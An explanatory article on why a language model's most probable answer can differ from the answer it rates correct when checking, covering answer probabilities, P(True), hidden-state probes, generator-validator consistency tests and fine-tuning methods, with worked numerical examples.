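# Why a language model's most probable answer can differ from the one it internally rates correct

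## What are the different ways to ask a model which answer is correct?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in a text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is to follow. It therefore assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question. The most probable answer is often one the model marks as correct when somebody shows it that answer and asks. But a model can give its highest probability to a wrong answer and still mark that answer wrong, or carry a signal in its internal state that ranks the right answer first.

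A generator–validator gap is a systematic disagreement between the answers a model produces and the answers it accepts when checking. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) uses "generator" and "validator" for the same model, with the same parameters (the numbers fixed by training), under two different prompts (input texts). The generator receives a question and produces an answer. The validator receives a question together with an answer and has to judge whether the answer is correct.

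The apparent gap between a model's most probable answer and the one it internally rates correct depends a good deal on how one measures it. Understanding why requires knowing roughly where a model's probabilities come from.

### From text to probabilities

Models work on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word may take several. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes the stack as a shared channel in which each layer reads the current vectors and adds its own output to them. Part of that output comes from attention, which moves information between token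 positions, and part comes from a small network that works on each position separately and often retrieves facts.

After the last layer, a matrix converts the hidden state at the final position into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are logits. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of all the results:

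P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Here *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

The numbers in this example are made up. A user asks a model "What is the capital of Australia?" and tells it to reply with only the name. The right answer is Canberra, but Sydney is a tempting wrong answer because it is a much larger city. Suppose "Sydney" is one token and "Canberra" is two, "Can" and "berra". The logits for the first token are 5.0 for "Sydney", 4.4 for "Can" and 2.5 for "Mel" (the start of "Melbourne"), and all others are too low to matter. Softmax converts these three logits to probabilities of 0.61, 0.34 and 0.05.

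An answer of several tokens needs one more step. The model produces a token, adds it to the text, and computes fresh probabilities for the next one, so the probability of a whole answer *a* to a question *q* is a product:

P(a|q) = P(a₁|q) × P(a₂|q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ|q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

If "berra" follows "Can" with probability 0.98, Canberra gets 0.34 × 0.98, or about 0.33. Sydney gets 0.61. (The marker that ends an answer is a token too, and its probability belongs in the product. In the example it is close enough to 1 to leave out.)

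### Three ratings of one answer

The answer probability, P(a|q), is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the answer's tokens. It takes the least computation of the ratings, because the model already computes these probabilities when it answers. To rate an answer the model never gave, one appends it to the question, runs the model once over the whole text, and reads off the probability of each answer token. This rating assumes that the probability of a string of words tracks the correctness of what the words mean, but length also affects that probability. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that the probability of a sequence shrinks exponentially as it gets longer, because every further token multiplies it by a number below one. A common fix is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead of their product, though Kuhn and colleagues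 note that this has little theoretical justification.

A more direct method is to ask the model whether a proposed answer is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model answer a question, then gave it a second prompt that repeated the question, added the proposed answer, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and ended where the letter should come. P(True) is the probability of the "True" option. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, apply softmax to the logits of "A" and "B" alone, so P(True) depends only on the difference between them. If "A" leads by 1.5 when the proposed answer is Canberra, P(True) is 0.82. If "B" leads by 0.6 when it is Sydney, P(True) is 0.35. The two values can add up to more than one because they come from separate questions.

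P(True) requires an extra run of the model for each candidate answer, and its results depend on the wording of the second prompt. Kadavath and colleagues, whose largest model had 52 billion parameters, found that without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated, meaning that its scores did not match how often the answers were right. The scores were typically near 0.5. Adding worked examples improved the calibration. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped.

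Asking a model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage differs from P(True) and seems less reliable. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels, and a choice between answering and passing. If stated confidence were one stable quantity, the three formats should rank the answers in much the same order. The rank correlations between them ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, below the minimum of 0.60 that the researchers had set.

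The last rating bypasses the model's output and comes from a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, here correctness, from hidden states. A probe is usually linear, which means it multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The weights are learned from labelled examples. Gekhman and colleagues used 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly. For each, they took the correct answer and an incorrect one sampled at a setting that makes errors more likely. They fitted one probe per layer and kept the layer that did best on a separate set of questions. Training on half as many questions gave almost the same performance. *LUMOS* (2026) uses much the same method, with the hidden state at the last token of the answer as the probe's input.

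Besides labels, a probe needs access to the model's internals, which companies often do not give. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024), which compares such estimators on eight models, recommends prompting methods when labels or access are missing. Even with full access, Barez and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows that information is present in a hidden state, not that the model uses it. The information may be left over from earlier processing, or the probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with correctness.

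Ghosh and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they fitted probes to predict, before a model had answered, whether repeated samples of its answer would disagree. In 9 of 11 tests on factual recall, the probe at the earliest layer where probing worked did no better than a classifier given only the words of the question.

With made-up probe scores added, the Canberra example looks like this:

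| Proposed answer | Answer probability P(a\|q) | P(True) | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Canberra | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The generator's most probable answer is Sydney. The validator rejects Sydney and accepts Canberra, and the probe agrees with the validator.

Gekhman and colleagues give a messier, real example from Google's Gemma 2 9B, which was asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but a BMW engine has the same name. The answer probability was 0.761 for "BMW", 0.012 for "Volvo" and almost zero for "Volvo Buses". P(True) was 0.98 for both "Volvo Buses" and the wrong answer "BMW Group". Only the probe ranked the two correct answers highest, with 0.465 for "Volvo Buses" and 0.080 for "Volvo". Even so, accepting only answers that the probe scored above 0.5 would have meant rejecting all of them. A rating that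 is good for ranking answers can be bad for deciding which ones to accept, and vice versa.

### How to score a rating

Gekhman and colleagues graded the ratings in the Volvo case by pairing each of the two correct answers with each of four incorrect ones and counting the pairs in which the correct answer got the higher rating. Answer probability was higher for the correct answer in three of the eight pairs, P(True) in five, and the probe's score in all eight.

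Most studies use a measure closely related to this count, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Only the order of the scores matters, so a rating can reach an AUROC of 1 even if its numbers are far off as probabilities.

An AUROC usually pools answers to many different questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) explains that a probe can score well on this pooled comparison just by detecting which questions are hard, which doesn't help when comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. The same-question comparison is more informative about the generator–validator gap, because the issue is whether the model can tell Canberra from Sydney, not whether it can tell that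 questions about capital cities are hard.

### Three meanings of "most probable answer"

The phrase "the model's most probable answer" is ambiguous. It can refer to the answer the model gives under greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. It can refer to the mode, which is the single whole answer with the highest probability. Or it can refer to the meaning with the highest total probability across all the wordings that express it.

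The three coincide in the Canberra example because the user asked for a bare name. In a second invented case, the user sets no format and the model sometimes opens with "It's", which we treat as one token. The first token is "It's" with probability 0.38, "Sydney" with 0.32 and "Can" with 0.30, and "Can" is always followed by "berra". After "It's", Melbourne has probability 0.45, Canberra 0.40 and Sydney 0.15.

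| Answer as worded | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Canberra | 0.30 × 1 | 0.30 |
| It's Melbourne | 0.38 × 0.45 | 0.17 |
| It's Canberra | 0.38 × 0.40 | 0.15 |
| It's Sydney | 0.38 × 0.15 | 0.06 |

Greedy decoding returns "It's Melbourne" because it picks the most likely opening before it reaches the city. The mode, or most probable complete answer, is "Sydney". If we add up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning, Canberra is the most probable at 0.45, followed by Sydney at 0.38 and Melbourne at 0.17. The same probabilities therefore give three different answers depending on the method, so a study that finds a gap with one method may find none with another.

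The total probability of a meaning is the hardest to measure. An answer's probability is split among its different wordings, called surface forms, and P(a|q) always refers to one wording. Kuhn and colleagues define the total as the sum of P(a|q) over all sequences that share a meaning. Nobody can list all of these sequences, so the researchers sample a limited number of answers and use a second, smaller model to help group them. Two answers belong together if, given the question, each implies the other. In their example, "Paris" has a probability of 0.5 and "It's Paris" has 0.4, so the meaning they share has a probability of 0.9.

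### What "knows" stands for

"The model knows the capital of Australia" and "the model rates Canberra correct" are shorthand for the measurements above. A model rates an answer correct if P(True) or a probe gives that answer a high score. It knows a fact, in the sense Gekhman and colleagues propose, to the degree that a particular rating puts correct answers above incorrect ones. The same model can therefore know a fact by one rating and not by another.

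Neither word implies a belief or an intention to hide one. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined disagreements between probes and outputs, from which some researchers have concluded that models "lie". They found that in many cases the probe was better calibrated on uncertain answers but did not get more answers right with high confidence.

A model does not have to represent whether its answer is correct. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) argues that refusing a question is the model's own decision, so it must leave some trace in the hidden states, whereas correctness also depends on the world outside the model. In the paper's tests on small models, hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt.

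The candidate explanations for the gap are these, and more than one may be true at once:

- **scoring of strings:** probability attaches to wordings, while correctness attaches to meanings;
- **decoding:** choosing one token at a time can miss the model's most probable answer;
- **training-data frequency:** an answer can be probable because it is common in the training text;
- **failed recall:** the model has stored the fact, but the question does not bring it out;
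- **competing circuits:** separate parts of the network push towards different answers;
- **over-reading by probes:** the probe picks up information that the model itself never uses.

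## How often does a model reject its own answer when asked to check it?

The most direct way to look for a generator–validator gap is to ask a model whether an answer it has just given is right. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8?" with 15, but replied "False" when asked whether 7+8=15 was true or false. Li and colleagues, who report this example, devised a test to measure how often such contradictions occur.

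### The generator–validator test

Each task has two templates. The first turns an input into a question for the generator. The second puts the generator's answer into a question for the validator, which has to reply with one of two labels. In one arithmetic example, the generator has to give a correct and an incorrect answer to 89541 − 9374, and it gives 80167 and 98815. The validator then receives the subtraction with one of these answers and has to label it true or false.

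Li and colleagues randomized their consistency tests because a validator that said "True" to everything would get 100% if the score were simply the share of the model's answers that it accepts. In some tasks, the validator randomly sees either an answer that the generator meant to be correct or one that it meant to be incorrect. The pair is consistent if the validator says "True" to an answer meant to be correct or "False" to one meant to be incorrect. In the other tasks, the validator chooses between two options in random order, and the pair is consistent if it picks the option that matches the generator's intention. In both kinds of task, a validator that always gives the same label scores about 50%.

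The six tasks were:

- adding and subtracting numbers of up to five digits;
- "plan arithmetic", which means changing one number in an equation such as 4×19 + 3×11 = 109 to reach a new total;
- trivia questions;
- giving harmless replies to harmful questions;
- staying in character when a writing task conflicts with the character's beliefs;
- rewriting a text in a given style.

GPT-4, tested in June 2023, was consistent 75.8% of the time. GPT-3.5 did slightly better, at 79.1%, and the open model Alpaca-30B managed 59.9%. GPT-4's average covers a wide range, from 95.3% on trivia to 52.0%, about the level of guessing, on staying in character. (The GPT averages leave out the harmful questions, because those models gave the same stock reply whatever the input.)

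The quarter of GPT-4's pairs that were inconsistent may include some in which it didn't reject its own answer. A pair also counts as inconsistent if the generator is asked for a wrong answer but accidentally gives a right one, and the validator correctly accepts it. On trivia, the validator chooses between the generator's "correct" answer and its "misleading" one, so weak misleading answers make the choice easier and raise the validator's score.

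### Results for newer models

The most recent broad comparison is by Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. They ran 12 tests on ten models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which have since had successors. In each test, a model produces something that depends on a concept, such as an example of Bayes' rule, and then judges whether its product meets the original requirement. Because guessing is easier on some tests than on others, they rescaled the results:

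adjusted agreement = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

Guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. GPT-4's 75.8% in the 2023 test would be about 0.52 on this scale.

Across the ten models, adjusted agreement averaged 0.89 when they judged a single example they had given of a concept, but 0.60 when they judged their own lists of examples. In a harder test, the models rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solved it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, which is within one standard error of guessing. A model that failed this test may have got either the rewrite or the solution wrong.

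Random variation explains only part of the disagreement. When Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 of the tests five times each, an average of 92% of the runs matched the majority result. Their tests differ too much from the 2023 ones to show a trend, but models were still contradicting themselves two years later.

### Why checking can be easier than answering

When the validator contradicts the model's answer, many researchers expect the validator to be right more often, but the contradiction alone doesn't show which is. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates three kinds of gap because checking may be easier for a different reason in each.

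The gap between generating and checking factual answers resembles the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list. A validator chooses between two labels, such as "True" and "False", while a generator chooses from the whole vocabulary, usually several times in a row, and one bad token can make the answer wrong. Similarly, in statistics it is generally easier to learn a boundary between right and wrong cases than the full distribution of questions and answers.

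Computational gaps arise when a solution takes much more work to find than to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The general version of this idea is the conjecture that P is not equal to NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but not found quickly.

A reader can recognise great prose without being able to write it, and a model can rate a stronger model's text above its own without being able to match it. These aesthetic gaps are the hardest to measure because there is no agreed right answer. A similar gap may exist for tact and relevance in conversation. Sieker and Zarrieß found in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* that many models were substantially better at judging whether language suited its context than at producing suitable language.

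Davidson and colleagues found in training experiments that models learned to verify invented facts before they could produce them. They also tested GPT 5.4 on the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. The model produced the right score 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the score of one of these games and Alice is right. If they ask the model to check both scores, it accepts only Alice's in 70% of cases, only Bob's in 2.4%, both in 10% and neither in 17.6%. These figures come from multiplying the separate rates, which assumes the two verdicts are independent. Asking the model to check a score is therefore much more useful here than asking it for the score.

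The comparison still overstates the validator's advantage, because random guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right but almost no basketball scores. A model that knew half of the scores and guessed the rest would be right about 50% of the time as a generator and 75% as a validator. GPT 5.4 averaged 84% as a validator, so it probably recognised more scores than it could recall, but its advantage after allowing for guessing is closer to 9 points than 34. Each measured rate also has a margin of error of five to seven points.

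In Davidson and colleagues' tests, raising the reasoning effort did not close the gap. It did not much change the accuracy of the answers or the overall accuracy of the checks, but it made OpenAI's models more willing to accept both true and false statements.

### Evidence that models are not better at checking

One way to avoid the guessing problem is to score answering and checking with the same measure. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had each model answer a question several times, then pick the best of its answers. The generation score was the quality of a randomly chosen answer. The discrimination score was the quality of the answer the model picked. If models were better at checking than at answering, the answers they picked should be better than random ones.

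In 54 of 56 experiments, covering school mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and instruction following, the model's choice was not significantly better than a random one. One of the two exceptions was LLaMA-2 70B on trivia, where choosing raised its accuracy from 53.2% to 56.4%. For LLaMA-2 7B, choosing lowered accuracy from 37.1% to 20.2%. Adding worked examples or step-by-step reasoning to the prompts did not change the overall result.

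This is good evidence against relying on a model to pick its own best answer, but weaker evidence that models cannot recognise correct answers. Choosing among a model's attempts can change the score only on questions where some attempts are right and others are wrong. Some of the differences were also positive but too small to be significant. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier found that seeing several of its own attempts helped a model rate one of them, so comparing attempts can help.

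Trivia tests may measure memory as well as checking. Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, removed memory from the comparison by giving two models a passage that contained the information they needed. Each model answered a question about the passage and then judged its own answer. On three of four benchmarks, the models were more accurate at answering than at judging, even though guessing helps a lot in judging. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

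Bandyopadhyay also found that, when judging, the models attended to the passage three to five times less than when answering, and barely attended to the proposed answer. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, but the pattern fits models judging answers without checking them against the passage. Training did not remove the asymmetry. Fine-tuning the models to answer made them accept too many answers, and fine-tuning them to judge made their answers worse.

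If answering and judging drew on the same knowledge, a model should judge well on the questions it can answer and badly on the others. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested this with 11 models that judged the answers of three other, mostly weaker models on 21 tasks. Models that were better at answering were also better at judging overall. But this comparison does not account for a strong bias. All 11 models called answers correct too often, by an average of 11 to 22 percentage points depending on the model. A model with this bias judges well whenever the answer is right.

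Lin and colleagues therefore compared the two abilities question by question while holding the correctness of the judged answer fixed. Let *G* be 1 if the judge answers the question correctly itself, *J* be 1 if its verdict is correct, and *A* be 1 if the answer it is judging is correct (each is 0 otherwise). The partial correlation between *G* and *J* is

r(G,J|A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) · r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²)]

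where each *r* on the right is an ordinary correlation. A value of 0 means that, with *A* held fixed, answering a question correctly has no linear relationship with judging it correctly. In 25 of the 33 combinations of model and dataset that they report in detail, the value was below 0.3. It never reached 0.5. Judging seems to be a partly separate ability, and this makes it less surprising that a model can give an answer and then reject it.

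### The effect of the wrong options

A validator looks better when the wrong answers are easy to reject. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is much easier to reject than "London" as the capital of France. Accuracy also depends on how many of the proposed answers are wrong. If only one in ten is wrong, a validator that accepts everything is 90% accurate, so a useful one has to exceed 90%.

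West, Lu and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Generative AI Paradox* that models can learn to produce expert-like work without the understanding a human would need to produce it. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write answers for 13 language datasets, and crowd workers judged whether these answers and the datasets' human-written ones were correct. The models and the workers also tried to choose the right answer from a set of candidates. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model was better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them.

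West and colleagues then varied the wrong candidates. On XSUM, a dataset of news summaries, GPT-4 always chose the right summary when the alternatives were off-topic. When the alternatives were subtly wrong, its accuracy fell to 19%, while people remained accurate in both cases.

The paradox compares models with people, so it does not establish that a model is worse at checking than at answering in absolute terms. Humans also wrote the correct options in these language tests. Jiang and colleagues note that a model might never have produced those options, so their own test uses only the model's answers. West and colleagues also tested models on questions about text the models had generated, and found frequent errors there too. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a story in which friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that the story mentioned only one design.

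The wrong answers that matter for the generator–validator gap are those the model itself is likely to generate. For example, a model may reject "Banana" as the capital of Australia but still accept "Sydney".

### Does making the two sides agree make the model more accurate?

The rate at which a model accepts its own answers does not, alone, show how well it catches its mistakes. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and then checks each answer. If it checked perfectly, it would accept the 70 right answers and reject the 30 wrong ones, so it would agree with itself 70% of the time. If it accepted only 40 of the right answers and all 30 wrong ones, the rate would also be 70%. If it accepted every answer, the rate would be 100%, even though it had caught no errors.

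Li and colleagues used training to try to make a model's answers and its checks agree more often. In their method, consistency fine-tuning, a model answers questions and checks its answers, the researchers discard every pair in which the answer and the check disagree, and the model trains on the rest. They can repeat the process with the improved model, and nobody has to supply correct answers. The researchers hoped that answers would be more likely to be right when the checks agreed with them. On trivia questions, answers from the pairs that agreed were about 10% more accurate than answers from the pairs that didn't.

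Three rounds of this raised Alpaca-30B's average consistency from 65.1% to 94.1%. (The starting figure is higher than the 59.9% above because the model reasoned step by step on the arithmetic tasks.) Training on all the pairs, without discarding any, had no such effect. Accuracy improved as well, by an average of 14% for the generator and 6.5% for the validator, but the gains were uneven, as three of the tasks illustrate:

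| Task | Measure (%) | Before | After 1 round | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in character | Consistency | 49.0 | 87.0 | 98.0 |
| | Generator score | 41.8 | 77.7 | 83.7 |
| | Validator accuracy | 81.7 | 91.6 | 99.6 |
| Trivia | Consistency | 79.9 | 92.8 | 96.4 |
| | Generator score | 66.3 | 67.1 | 67.5 |
| | Validator accuracy | 65.4 | 69.1 | 69.6 |
| Plan arithmetic | Consistency | 71.2 | 82.4 | 97.0 |
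| | Generator score | 44.1 | 63.1 | 47.5 |
| | Validator accuracy | 97.0 | 96.5 | 96.3 |

On staying in character, the model improved at both generating and checking answers, and the two agreed more often. On trivia, the model eventually agreed with itself almost always but still got about a third of the answers wrong. The gap between consistency and accuracy was clearest in plan arithmetic, where consistency rose by nearly 15 points between the first and third rounds while the generator lost most of its earlier improvement.

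Consistency fine-tuning considers only whether the validator accepts the generator's answers. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that the generator and validator should also agree about less likely answers. For example, Gemma-2-2B rates "fruit" as the most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of", yet answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. The paper measures the gap between generator and validator as the correlation between their scores over many candidate answers. The generator's score is its log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the answer's first token. The validator's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability of "Yes" to its probability of "No".

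Their training method takes two answers that the generator ranks clearly apart and pushes the validator towards the same order. Leaving out a scaling constant, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(*u*₁ − *u*₂)

Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the log-probabilities of "Yes" for the answer the generator prefers and for the other answer, and σ maps their difference to the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the validator favours the generator's preferred answer more strongly, whether or not that answer is correct.

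RankAlign raised the correlation by an average of 31.8 points on a scale where 100 is perfect, but accuracy did not improve with it. For Gemma-2-2B on trivia, the correlation rose from 19.4 to 56.8, while the generator's mean reciprocal rank fell from 52.8 to 9.6. (This measure averages 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, scaled so that 100 means the correct answer always came first.) Reciprocal rank fell little for the two Llama models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers raised Gemma's reciprocal rank to 59.3 but left its correlation nearly unchanged at 18.4. Either agreement or accuracy can therefore improve without the other. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, warns that earlier methods of this sort risk suppressing correct answers.

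In *The Consensus Game*, Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023) reconcile the generator and validator without any training by treating answering as a cooperative game. The generator is told at random to give a correct or an incorrect answer. The validator sees only the answer and guesses which instruction the generator received, and both win if the guess is right. Under this rule alone, the players could settle on an arbitrary code, such as treating every right answer as wrong, so the game also penalizes each player for moving away from its original probabilities. The procedure searches for a stable pair of strategies and uses them to rerank the candidate answers. With this ranking, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 65-billion-parameter version on several benchmarks. Since the game supplies no correct answers, the improvement has to come from combining information already in the generator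 and validator.

A simpler method is to show the model its own answer when it judges someone else's. Lin and colleagues found that this raised the partial correlation between answering and judging by about 0.35 on average. Some of that increase follows from the method itself, because a judge that compares every answer with its own will tend to be right only when its own answer is right. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the method improved judging only for models that answered more than half of the questions correctly.

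Consistency may even be a warning sign when comparing models. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested ten models on medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, and found that the more consistent models repeated more of them, after adjusting for performance on medical exam questions (p = 0.036). The pattern held only between models. Within a single model, greater consistency on a concept did not predict more mistakes about it. The correlation calls for caution because it rests on only ten models. The researchers also could not rule out that some models say yes more often, and so approve both their good answers and their bad ones.

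## Do a model's hidden states judge answers better than its words do?

A validator's verdict is read from the probabilities the model assigns to words. A probe rates an answer from the model's hidden states alone. If the probe ranks answers better than both P(a|q) and P(True), the hidden states contain information about correctness that neither probability captures.

### Early evidence from probes

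*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) fed about 6,000 true and false statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", to Meta's model OPT-6.7B and trained probes to tell them apart. Each probe was trained on statements about five subjects and tested on a sixth, so that knowing about cities or animals would not be enough. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) repeated the experiment on the larger LLaMA-30B with an extra dataset of capital cities. Its probes were right 69% to 97% of the time, depending on the subject and the layer.

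Burns and colleagues (2022) did without labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, they trained a probe on pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probe's outputs for the two statements, training minimizes

loss = (1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The squared bracket is small when the outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The minimum is small when one output is close to 0, so including it stops the probe from returning 0.5 for everything. This method, contrast-consistent search, was often more than 80% accurate. It tended to be slightly more accurate than the models' own replies about whether a statement was true.

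Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, probed answers that the models had written themselves. They found that a probe's performance depends a good deal on which token's hidden state it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the probe works best at "Hartford". For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, moving the probe from the end of the response to the answer tokens raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85. P(True) reached 0.74 at best, and the lowest logit among the answer's tokens reached 0.75.

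Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one with the highest probe score. This improved accuracy on all three tasks they tried, by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions, including those where right and wrong answers were about equally common. The gains were also large where one wrong answer made up at least half of the samples, but the most frequent answer to those questions is wrong by definition, so many other ways of choosing would also do better than picking it.

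### Ranking every answer to the same question

These studies suggested that models know more than they express, but they did not define what that would mean. Gekhman and colleagues proposed a definition and tested it on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Their measure, K, is the pair count from the Volvo B58 example turned into a share. For a rating *S*, a question *q*, its correct answers *a* and its plausible incorrect answers *ã*, it is

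K = (number of pairs with *S*(*q*, *a*) > *S*(*q*, *ã*)) / (number of pairs)

A tie counts as a failure. A stricter measure, K\*, is 1 if every pair is ranked correctly and 0 otherwise. The full definition of K averages over different phrasings of the question, but the study used one phrasing to save computation. The study defines a model as having hidden knowledge if a rating computed from its hidden states has a higher average K than every rating computed from its output probabilities, by a statistically significant margin.

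The test used about 1,700 questions per model, on topics such as a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label. Each has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so guessing rarely works. The researchers collected the model's greedy answer to each question and 1,000 sampled answers. In 64% of cases, these did not include the dataset's own answer, so the researchers added it. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, labelled all the answers by comparing them with the dataset's.

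Sampling the wrong answers from the model makes the test hard. The researchers checked 1,080 labels by hand and estimated that more than 99% of all labels were right. Even so, one wrong label can change K\* from 0 to 1 or back.

The probe had a higher average K than P(a|q), its length-adjusted version and P(True) for all three models and all four types of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best rating based on output probabilities (an increase from 0.50 to 0.70, for example, would be 40%). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, where P(True) did unusually well. P(True) beat the other two output ratings in every case, so asking a model to check an answer reveals some knowledge that is missing from the probability it gives that answer.

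Gemma's full set of ratings for the Volvo B58 question shows how K works:

| Answer | Correct? | P(a\|q) | Length-adjusted | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
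| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 |
| K\* | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With P(a|q), "Volvo" scores above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores above none, so three of the eight pairs are ranked correctly. Adjusting for length lifts "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", leaving two correct pairs. With P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores above three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" scores above only "BMW engines" and "Stellantis". The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but if its score for "Volvo" had been 0.02 lower, K would have been 0.875 and K\* would have been 0.

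The result also depends on the list including tempting wrong answers. If "Volvo" and "BMW engines" had been the only candidates, all four ratings would have ranked them correctly.

### Right answers that the model never gives

Gemma did not produce "Volvo Buses" once in 1,000 attempts, although it did produce "Volvo". The models often did worse, and in 56% of the questions all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the dataset's answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated that answer. Gekhman and colleagues also found that in 7.2% of the questions, no sampled answer was correct in any wording, the dataset's answer had a probability below 0.01, and K\* was 1.

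To see what this means for accuracy, they compared several ways of choosing one answer per question:

| Answer chosen | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 13.3 |
| Greedy answer | 21.2 |
| Most frequent sample | 22.0 |
| Highest P(a\|q) | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, with the right answer added to the list | 32.0 |
| A correct sample whenever there is one | 44.3 |

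Choosing by probe score beats greedy decoding by 2.5 points, but choosing by P(a|q) already beats it by 1.1. The 32.0% can't be reached in practice because somebody has to supply the right answer, but it indicates how much a model could gain from a better way of generating candidates. The last row shows a weakness of the probe. The models produced at least one correct answer to 44.3% of the questions, and in nearly half of these cases the probe ranked a wrong answer first. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

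A large gap in K does not guarantee a large gain in accuracy. Gemma had the largest gap in K, but the probe raised its accuracy by one point, from 22.7% to 23.7%. Llama had the smallest gap and gained 3.3 points. This can happen because K improves whenever a right answer moves above some wrong ones, even if the right answer does not rank first, as it must for accuracy to improve. The comparison leaves out P(True), the best of the output ratings, so it does not show whether a probe chooses better answers than the validator would.

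### What the labels add

A probe learns from thousands of labelled examples, while Gekhman and colleagues measured P(True) with a prompt that contained none. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore come from its training rather than from the model.

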